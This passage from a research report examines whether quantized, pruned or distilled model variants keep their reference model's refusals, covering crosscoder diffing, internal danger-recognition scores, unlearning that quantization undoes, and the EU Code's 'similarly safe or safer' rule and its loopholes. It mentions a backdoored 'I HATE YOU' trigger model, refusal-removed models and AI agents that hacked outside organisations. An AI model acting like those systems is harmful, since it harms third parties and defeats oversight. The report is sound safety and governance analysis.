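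Minder and colleagues detect both faults with a test called latent scaling. They take a feature that supposedly belongs only to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits what the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained in the base model. They then divide this by the multiple found in the same way for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, while a feature truly specific to the chat model would have a ratio close to zero. A similar ratio, calculated on the rebuilt activations, detects decoupling. They count a feature as specific only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

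The proposed remedy replaces the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of texts, it keeps a fixed number of the most active features, an average of 100 per text in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink useful directions to zero length. It also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the two halves would use up two of the limited number of active features. With this rule, most of the features labelled as chat-only passed the scaling test, and they were easier to understand. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult about French people, and another showed the opposite pattern. If a cheaper variant lost one of these features, a single overall refusal score might not reveal it.

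About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. This fits Banterhearts' finding that a changed template can weaken refusals, so internal comparisons too have to use each model's real template.

BatchTopK doesn't remove every bias. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a dictionary too small for every concept tends to learn shared features instead of specific ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the remaining specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated texts. They required some features to be shared and gave those a lower penalty, which made the specific features clearer. They also tested a conspicuous difference they already knew about, by comparing an ordinary assistant with one that other researchers had trained to repeat "I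 HATE YOU" on a trigger. About 90% of the specific features related to the planted behaviour.

### Simpler comparisons

A quantized copy has the same layers and the same number of activations as its reference model, so the developer can subtract the reference's activations from the copy's. If the reference's activations on a token are (6, 8) and the copy's are (6.2, 7.5), the difference is (0.2, −0.5). Averaging the size of these differences over many texts shows in which layers and on which kinds of text the activations changed most, but not what the changes mean.

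A developer can train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared this method with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They added each method's estimate of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the real chat model's. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

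When Minder and colleagues instead added the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, it also closed 60% of the gap, so what the crosscoder missed affected the model's behaviour as much as what it found. For the autoencoder trained on differences, the part it failed to rebuild closed 30% of the gap. The crosscoder did better at the start of a response, where it closed 78% of the gap. That is encouraging for refusals, which often depend on the first few tokens.

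Another option is to reuse an autoencoder already trained on the reference model. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, continues training such an autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and examines which features change.

A developer who cares only about refusals can compare a single direction in the two models' activations, usually found by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. This comparison can be badly misleading by itself, since Kadadekar found that the direction barely changed in copies that had lost most of their refusals. Measuring how strongly each harmful prompt activates the direction would be more useful.

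### Recognising danger before answering

A protocol from 2026 measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones before it writes anything. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, applied it to six models, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt, and the researchers record its activations at every layer just before the first token of the answer.
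2. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates how a change at each layer would carry through to the final layer. It turns the activations into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use.
3. A program counts how many of the top 100 words at each layer appear in a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, and adds up the counts.
4. The researchers compare the counts for 313 harmful prompts with those for 320 harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

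The resulting score, SafetyAUC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the model's internal words don't separate the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. A second word list measures willingness to comply. The study combines the two scores into a "safety headroom", which falls if the model gets worse at recognising harmful prompts or if signs of compliance shift towards them.

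At 8 bits, no model's SafetyAUC changed by more than about 0.01. The table shows the results at 4 bits. An answer counts as harmful if a separate grading model scored it 0.5 or higher.

| Model | SafetyAUC at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change in headroom | Harmful answers, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.000 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | −0.006 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
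| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | −0.004 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | −0.041 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.003 | 0.000 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusals removed | 0.593 | +0.086 | +0.073 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

The method clearly picks out the model whose refusals were deliberately removed, but the meaning of the smaller changes is less clear. Three ordinary Qwen models lost headroom at 4 bits, but none gave more harmful answers. Prosvirnin and colleagues see the method as an early warning of damage that behavioural tests would miss. Stronger attacks might reveal such damage, but nobody has run them on these copies, so the lost headroom could also be harmless. The compliance list is the weaker of the two because polite refusals use some of the same words.

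The model with extra safety training recognised danger as well as any of the others, yet the grader marked a third of its answers as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute much of this to the grader, which they think penalised the model for explaining a refusal and then offering safe alternatives. An internal score avoids that kind of error, but its main limitation is that it can't show what the model will do next, because a model can recognise a dangerous request and still help with it. Prosvirnin and colleagues state that passing their test only clears a model for behavioural testing and doesn't certify it as safe.

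### Models with different architectures

A distilled student or a smaller sibling may have fewer layers and fewer activations than the reference, so one model's activations can't be directly subtracted from the other's. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) made the first such comparison of models from different developers. The researchers first had to match up stretches of text because the models divide text into tokens differently.

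They also changed the crosscoder to find more model-specific features. The new version divides the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second and shared features. It fixes at zero any decoder weights that would let a model-specific feature contribute to the other model. On artificial data with known differences, it found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder but generally produced more false positives.

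They first compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

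The copyright feature is the most relevant to a cheaper variant, because it shows that the method can find a refusal mechanism that one model has and the other lacks. But Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that most features labelled as specific to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The other model has no equivalent direction for such a feature, but it may still have the concept. They therefore recommend using the method to suggest differences, then checking each one by strengthening or weakening the feature and by testing the model's answers.

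The search can also miss real differences. With three random seeds, the crosscoder found the Communist Party feature every time, but found the American exceptionalism feature and some narrower features about China in only two runs. Versions that set aside 1% or 3% of the dictionary for specific features, instead of 5%, also missed some of the narrower ones.

A difference in size can produce features that only one model has. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on three models of increasing size and found that the middle layers of the smallest had a different set of features from those of the two larger models. A developer comparing a small variant with its larger reference model should therefore expect many differences unrelated to safety training. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones and concluded that crosscoders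 still need substantial changes to capture differences between such dissimilar designs.

### How well these methods suit cheaper variants

Most published crosscoder studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. One exception, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), follows a model through its original training. Literature searches found no crosscoder study of a quantized or pruned model, and none comparing a distilled student with its teacher.

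*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) compared base models with the same models after distillation had taught them to reason, and found new features for noticing and checking mistakes in the distilled models. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) made the same kind of comparison for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both show what distillation added to the student model, but a developer would have to compare the student with its teacher to learn which of the teacher's safety features it failed to acquire.

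Crosscoders are less suited to studying quantization than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can add a concept, which a crosscoder may list as a new feature. Quantization rounds the weights, making small changes to nearly all of them, so it is more likely to blur or weaken the features a model already has. A crosscoder gives each feature one activity level for both models and a fixed direction in each, so it is poor at detecting a feature that fails only occasionally.

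Suppose a refusal feature has a strength of 10 in both models on 99 of 100 harmful prompts, but drops to zero in the variant on the other. If the shared activity level is the same on all 100 prompts, the best length for the variant's direction is 99% of the reference's. The relative norm is then 0.99/1.99, or 0.497, so the feature looks almost perfectly shared. The failure shows up only as a large reconstruction error on one prompt. Minder and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates in different places.

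The closest test on quantized models measures existing features instead of looking for new ones. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 2 2B, unchanged, to both the original and quantized copies as they processed the same 500,000 tokens. For each of 7,144 active features, Duan correlated its activity in the original with its activity in the quantized copy. Duan classified a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, blurred if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

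| Bits per weight | Survived | Blurred | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Features that were never strongly active were the least likely to survive quantization. At 6 bits, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. A probe that relies on weak features could therefore stop working on a quantized copy, and the developer can check this by running the probe on both models.

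The 4-bit figures probably overstate the damage in the copies people use, because Duan simulated plain rounding with one step size for each output, while GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's block formats are designed to lose less. Duan reports that perplexity improved at 7 bits, but the original model's perplexity was unusually high, so this result is weaker evidence than the correlations. The share of features that survive also depends on the cut-off. In a smaller model at 6 bits, it was 80% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95.

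A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a feature still works. If quantization halved the strength of a refusal feature on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1, so the feature would count as surviving, although it might be too weak to cause a refusal. Duan did not measure refusals or test whether the blurred features affected behaviour.

Borobia and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the original and pruned versions of models and looked for matching features. In Gemma 2 2B, they could match 79% of the features after removing 30% of the weights with Wanda, compared with 21% when they removed the smallest weights instead. Both rates are far above the 4% for autoencoders trained with different seeds, but the pruning comparisons used a single reference seed, and starting both autoencoders from the same point would make their features easier to match.

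Rarely active features survived pruning better than common ones. This should favour refusal features, which are probably seldom active on ordinary text. But when Borobia and colleagues switched off individual features, those that had survived best affected the model's output no more than those that had survived worst. The number of surviving features is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour has survived.

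Their results also show that good reconstruction can be misleading. Removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, which means the model could hardly predict text. Yet an autoencoder trained on the original model still reconstructed the pruned model's activations well, leaving 2.4% of their variation unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning.

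### What an empty list of new features would show

If a developer compares a quantized copy with its original and finds no features specific to the copy, that is evidence that the copy hasn't gained a new and fairly common concept at the layer examined. It is only weak evidence that the copy still refuses what the original refuses, because a model can lose refusals without gaining a new concept.

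Even a new concept could be missing from the list. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders explained about 82% of the variation in the activations, and the remaining 18% could include the change that matters. Dumas and colleagues found that the part their crosscoder missed affected behaviour as much as the part it captured.

The training text also limits what a crosscoder can find. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of matched tokens from web pages and chats. A feature that is active on one token in a billion would probably not appear in such a sample, so the crosscoder couldn't learn it. A developer checking whether the cheaper variant has lost any refusals should add many harmful requests to the training text, in every language and format that matters. This helps only with the kinds of request that someone thinks to include.

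A crosscoder may also list model-specific features when the models don't differ in any important way. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version reserves part of the dictionary for such features, and training can fill those places regardless. The developer therefore needs to know how many model-specific features a harmless change produces. A good control is a pair of models that differ slightly and have already passed thorough behavioural tests, such as the reference and an 8-bit copy. Comparing the reference with itself won't provide this baseline, because identical activations contain no difference to find.

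Kaur's formula for unsuccessful searches also applies here. If a crosscoder has a two in three chance of finding a certain kind of difference, and follow-up checks remove all false alarms, finding nothing cuts the odds of such a difference to a third of what they were. To estimate that chance for a quantized model, the developer could remove one type of refusal from a copy of the reference model, quantize the copy, and see how often the method finds the loss. Until someone does this, the developer can best use internal comparisons to choose what to test next. If a feature for fraud requests is weaker in the variant, the developer can write new prompts about fraud and compare how often each model refuses them.

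## What regulators and developers accept

The European Union already has a written rule for inheritance, although it doesn't use that word. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted as safe. The Code came out on 10 July 2025 and is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

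The rule is in the Code's safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. Systemic risks come from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and they could have a significant effect across the EU. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations has such capabilities. A small distilled student model may fall below that threshold, in which case the chapter might not apply to it.

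### The EU's conditions

The developer first needs a safe reference model. A model has this status for one systemic risk at a time, so it could be a reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Appendix 2 of the chapter sets three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter came out, or the developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
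- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other companies' models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A second model then counts as similarly safe or safer, again for one risk at a time, if it meets three more:

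- After working through the ways the model could cause harm, the developer doesn't foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools a model can use) or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

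The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. This seems to conflict with the negligible margin of error in the benchmark condition. The two requirements are compatible if the developer declares a very small margin and runs a non-inferiority test on the benchmark scores. The Code doesn't prescribe this or any other method and gives no figure for either margin.

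### What a qualifying model is excused from

| Duty under the Code | Does it apply to a qualifying model? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | No, for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No, for the risk in question |
| An updated Model Report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | No, if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
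| A public summary of the Model Report | No |
| A public summary of the developer's safety framework | No, if all the developer's models qualify |
| A full risk assessment, with internal evaluations | Yes |
| A Model Report to the AI Office | Yes, with a justification of how both models meet the conditions |
| Monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents | Yes |

The rule therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. Its wording suggests that the drafters also expected it to reduce some internal work, because it refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the full assessment. But the measure that requires the assessment doesn't exempt similar models. It only excuses the developer from repeating parts of the same model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

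The developer's duties therefore depend on whether a quantized copy is a new model or a version of the old one, which the Code doesn't specify. Its glossary says a model can have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes or given different safeguards, but doesn't mention versions stored at lower precision. If the copy is a version, the developer describes it in the existing Model Report, including any differences in its risks and safeguards. The developer has to do a new full assessment only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the copy materially undermines the existing case for accepting the risks. If the copy is a new model, the developer has to assess it in full but can use Appendix 2 to skip the external evaluation.

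A developer who calls the copy a version still needs evidence that its propensities haven't changed materially. A paired refusal test could supply some of that evidence. For comparisons under Appendix 2, the glossary defines "model" as a single version, so a finding that an 8-bit copy is similarly safe doesn't cover the 4-bit copy.

The Code also exempts a model from its requirements for protecting against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A smaller, cheaper variant could qualify even if it refuses fewer harmful requests than its reference model.

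A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the variant or to complete everything it had skipped for the variant. The developer shouldn't use this period to put off dealing with a flaw that both models share. If the new evidence also casts doubt on the variant, the developer has to reassess it under the Code's ordinary rules and may have to restrict or withdraw it.

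### Where the rule can miss a loss of safety

The benchmark condition suits dangerous capabilities. If a variant knows less about viruses than its reference, it can usually give an attacker less help. But compression can lower a model's scores and its refusal rate together, or leave quality intact while refusals fall, as Kadadekar found. Here is an invented example:

| | Reference model | 4-bit copy |
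|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a virology test | 62% | 60% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | 98% | 80% |
| Harmful biology requests answered | 2% | 20% |

The copy meets the benchmark condition on the virology test, although it answers ten times as many harmful requests. The developer could include a refusal benchmark too, since the Code's evaluations cover propensities as well as capabilities. However, the condition requires scores "lower than or equal to" the reference's. On a test that counts refusals, a copy that refuses less often would score lower and pass. A sensible developer would count harmful answers instead, and the Code includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose. The wording still suggests that the drafters were thinking of capability tests.

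Weakened refusals fall instead under the condition on known differences, which covers both propensities and safeguards. That condition works if the developer has measured refusals on the copy. A developer who hasn't may know of no difference, and the question is then whether it should have foreseen one. Kadadekar's results make lost refusals foreseeable for small models stored with AWQ or GPTQ. The developer of a much larger model could reply that those experiments only covered models of up to about 7 billion weights, and that Prasad and Pal found little harm at 4 bits.

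The full assessment still requires internal tests of safeguards, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, so the gap is narrower than it first appears. These tests have to be thorough enough to justify how much the developer relies on the safeguards. If the case for releasing the copy depends on its refusals, the developer has to test them. The danger is that a developer will treat the reference's safeguard results as results for the copy, with no outside evaluator to object.

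Another weak point is that a model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment or a Model Report. Some of these models may not yet comply with the Act either, since the Commission gives those released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. This weakness matters little for new frontier models, because they would have to score no higher than a model from mid-2025. It matters more for compressed copies of the old models, which can easily meet the benchmark condition. Such a copy could match a reference whose safeguards nobody has assessed under the Code.

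The appendix also doesn't clearly prevent chains of comparisons. Suppose a developer releases five variants in turn, compares each with the one before, and finds that each scores 1 point higher on a biology benchmark. Each step might pass as a minor increase, but the fifth variant would score 5 points above the model that outside experts evaluated. A variant has to complete the full assessment before it can become a reference, but the text is unclear on whether an assessment without external evaluation counts as full. Comparing every variant with the original reference would prevent this drift.

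### When the cheaper model is just as capable

The benchmark condition is easiest to meet when the cheaper model is also weaker, but cheaper models aren't always weaker. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. If Astra were the reference, the developer couldn't assume that Sol was less dangerous because it was cheaper. The equal overall scores wouldn't show that Sol was as safe either, because two models with the same average can differ in biology or hacking, so the developer would need benchmarks for each systemic risk.

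The lower price also matters in itself, because the same budget would buy nearly seven times as many tasks. The Code's list of risk sources includes scalability and the number of users, but not price. A developer could reasonably treat a large price cut as a difference in affordances, which the third condition covers, but could also ignore the price and still claim to have followed the text.

Choosing a more capable reference makes the benchmark condition easier to meet. A cheap model that only equals last year's flagship will probably score below this year's. But the newer flagship may have been acceptable only because of strong safeguards. The cheap model would then need safeguards that are about as effective, or the difference could increase the risk and violate the third condition. The developer would have to compare the two models' remaining risk, given both their capabilities and their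 safeguards.

### Reasons for a light rule

Finding an external evaluator and completing the evaluation can take eight weeks or more. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and one example of an early search for evaluators is a public call open for another 20. A developer that offered a model at 8, 6 and 4 bits would have to arrange this for all three versions, and might stop offering some of them.

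The Code also exempts developers who look early for qualified evaluators and find none, which suggests that such evaluators are scarce. If they spend time on an 8-bit copy that behaves almost exactly like its original, they have less time for new frontier models. Requiring an outside evaluation for every change could even make models less safe, because repairing a variant's refusals also changes the model, and the repair would reach users later.

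These arguments are stronger reasons to skip the external evaluation than to skip the public summary. A summary takes little work to write once the Model Report exists. Without one, customers and researchers can't tell which models the rule was applied to, which references they were compared with or which benchmarks the developer chose. The developer could also test refusals with far less work than a full external evaluation, since a 2-point margin needs only 619 prompts at 4% churn. This test would not cover an attacker who adapts to the variant.

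### Enforcement and guidance

The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. Its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first choice. If these aren't enough, the Office can request information, test a model itself, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer who wrongly treats a variant as similarly safe could therefore face a fine or a request to withdraw it.

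*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The best-known cases so far concern incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. None of these reports mentions a dispute about a cheaper variant.

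The European Commission has published guidance on other parts of the safety chapter, but there appears to be none for Appendix 2, so developers still have to decide for themselves what a negligible margin is and which benchmarks are relevant. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who inside a company should manage systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on what should qualify someone as an independent evaluator. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by summer 2027.

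Critics of the wider system object that it leaves too much to developers. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims such as evaluation results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make the results hard to compare. That is a problem for Appendix 2 when the reference model belongs to another company, because the two sets of scores may not measure the same thing.

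*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This criticism applies only partly to Appendix 2, since a developer who uses it has to justify the claim in the Model Report. But the report goes to the AI Office, and because the developer is exempt from publishing a summary, no one else sees the choices.

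### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models mainly on the basis of the computing power used to train them. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. Because the original training counts, a quantized or pruned copy of a frontier model should still meet the definition, as should a student model made by pruning its teacher's weights.

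The law's definition doesn't mention the computing power used to train the teacher, so a developer could distil a frontier model into a much smaller student that starts from its own weights and that the law doesn't cover.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Whether a 4-bit copy needs its own report therefore depends largely on the developer's own criteria. Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 doesn't list conditions for relying on a reference model.

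The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It would have covered some distilled models that California's definition leaves out. The governor signed the Act after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may not include the distillation clause.

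### Developers' frameworks and system cards

Developers who want to use the EU rule can start from a safety framework template. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released it into the public domain a month after the Code came out. The template has example wording and blank sections for each company to fill in, and its risk assessment process includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

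OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. The company also still uses its own Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A variant that is exempt from a step under the Code could therefore still need that step under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A distilled model that gained no capability but refused fewer harmful requests would not match that example, so the example has the same bias as the EU's benchmark condition. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported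 in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, so the policy may soon change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has its own rules for Risk Reports, including when the company writes them and how outsiders review them. A model that the Code exempts from external evaluation could therefore still undergo external review under its developer's policy.

Two 2026 system cards show what developers carry over from a reference model to its variants. In the GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna share Sol's High capability ratings, with safeguards adapted to each model. Sharing the ratings is cautious because it doesn't lower a smaller model's rating for being weaker. Under the EU rule, OpenAI would still have to show that any lighter safeguards on Luna don't materially increase the risk compared with Sol.

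For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic settled the question of frontier capability by comparison with its larger models, but assessed alignment risk separately.

The Sonnet card also shows how much the choice of reference could matter under Appendix 2. If the reference for loss of control were an earlier Sonnet, the higher alignment risk that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5 would be a known difference in propensity, and Anthropic would have to argue that it wasn't material. If the reference were an Opus model, Anthropic might never have to address the comparison with earlier Sonnets. The Code lets the developer choose any model that qualifies as a reference, and doesn't require it to pick the most closely related model or the safest one.

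## Which parts of a reference model's safety case carry over

The EU's rule works risk by risk, but the safety case for each risk can rest on several claims, and compression doesn't affect them equally. For a risk such as help with cyberattacks, a developer usually relies on some mix of four claims:

- the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm
- its safeguards, mainly trained refusals, resist misuse
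- it doesn't pursue harmful aims of its own
- filters and monitors outside the model catch what remains

The safety case for a weak model may need only the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, while the case for a model that could clearly help an attacker has to rely on other claims. The portion that carries over to a 4-bit copy might therefore range from most of the case to very little, depending on which claims the developer relied on.

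### Lack of a dangerous capability

The capability claim seems the easiest to carry over, provided the reference model never learned the dangerous material. Rounding a model's weights adds no knowledge, so a copy that is slightly weaker than its reference should also be slightly less dangerous. This reasoning can fail if the reference did learn the material and the developer then used machine unlearning to train the model to forget it. Developers use unlearning because retraining a large model without the unwanted text costs too much.

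Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning survives compression. They applied six unlearning methods to 7-billion-weight models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also tried to protect other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%.

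The table shows one method's results on the novels. The score measures how closely the model continues a passage from the books, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Model | Original precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report about 89% retention at 4 bits, which is 75.6 divided by the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3. Compared with the uncompressed original, retention would be 76%, still almost six times the 13% before rounding. The 4-bit copies mostly scored slightly lower than the unlearned models on general tests of knowledge and truthfulness, so they looked weaker overall even though they retained more of what the developer had tried to remove. The model that had never seen the novels gained nothing from rounding.

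Unlearning fails in this way because it changes the weights very little. To protect a model's other abilities, researchers typically train it to forget with updates at least ten times smaller than in ordinary training. In the earlier example with outputs A and B, the 4-bit step was 0.10. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.28 to 0.26. Both values round to 0.30, so the 4-bit copy has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, so the two values stay distinct. A small change can still alter the 4-bit weight if it crosses a rounding boundary, since 0.36 rounds to 0.40 and 0.34 to 0.30, but most weights aren't that close to one.

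GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding on the news articles. Zhang and colleagues also found the problem when they tested RMU, a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, on the novels.

Later methods make larger changes to fewer weights. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights with larger steps and merged them into Llama-2-7B before rounding. With one such method, the 4-bit model's scores on the forgotten novels stayed near zero. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports almost no return of the novels at 4 bits. On the news articles, the model's score on questions about the forgotten material rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 35.4 scored by a 4-bit model that had never seen the articles.

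Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activations as it runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) calculates these alterations from the quantized model, so rounding can't erase them. The method also cut one model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the quantization tests were separate and used invented facts. Most evidence on quantization and unlearning comes from news, novels and similar material, so it is uncertain how much knowledge of weapons or hacking would return after quantization.

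To decide how to test the copy, a developer has to know why the reference model lacks a capability. If the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data, a benchmark on the copy mainly confirms what the developer already has reason to expect. If the developer relied on unlearning, the copy needs a full test at the precision that users will get, and the developer should compare its score with the reference model's scores from before and after unlearning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also suggests counting how many of the weights changed by unlearning still differ from their earlier values when both are rounded, a check that needs no prompts.

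### Trained refusals

The experiments on lost refusals already give a developer good reason to test this claim on every variant. Zhang and colleagues found another reason. They trained a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about famous people, and rounding the model to 4 bits partly reversed that training. The training was closer to refusal training than to forgetting, because the model could still fill in most of the blanks in sentences about the same people. Training lowered its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 25.7, and rounding raised it to 47.3. On questions designed to get round the training, rounding raised the score from 34.2 to 66.9, not far below the original model's 77.7.

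Ordinary safety training may change the weights more than a late fix does, which could be one reason many 4-bit models keep their refusals. Late fixes are probably at greater risk. If a developer discovers a jailbreak shortly before release and fixes it with a short round of training, the 4-bit copy may lose that fix but keep the older refusals. The developer should therefore include every late fix in the paired test suite.

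The list of harms, the test prompts and the acceptable failure rate can carry over from the reference's safety case, but the results can't. The variant needs its own non-inferiority tests and a search for new failures as thorough as the one done on the reference.

### Harmful aims

Developers support the claim that a model has no harmful aims partly with behavioural tests and partly with its training history, such as what the training rewarded. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that concentrate on the model's behaviour just before release. They want the argument to cover decisions throughout development, as it would for an aircraft engine. A copy made by rounding alone has the same training history as the reference, and rounding involves no rewards, so the part of the argument based on training history carries over fairly well.

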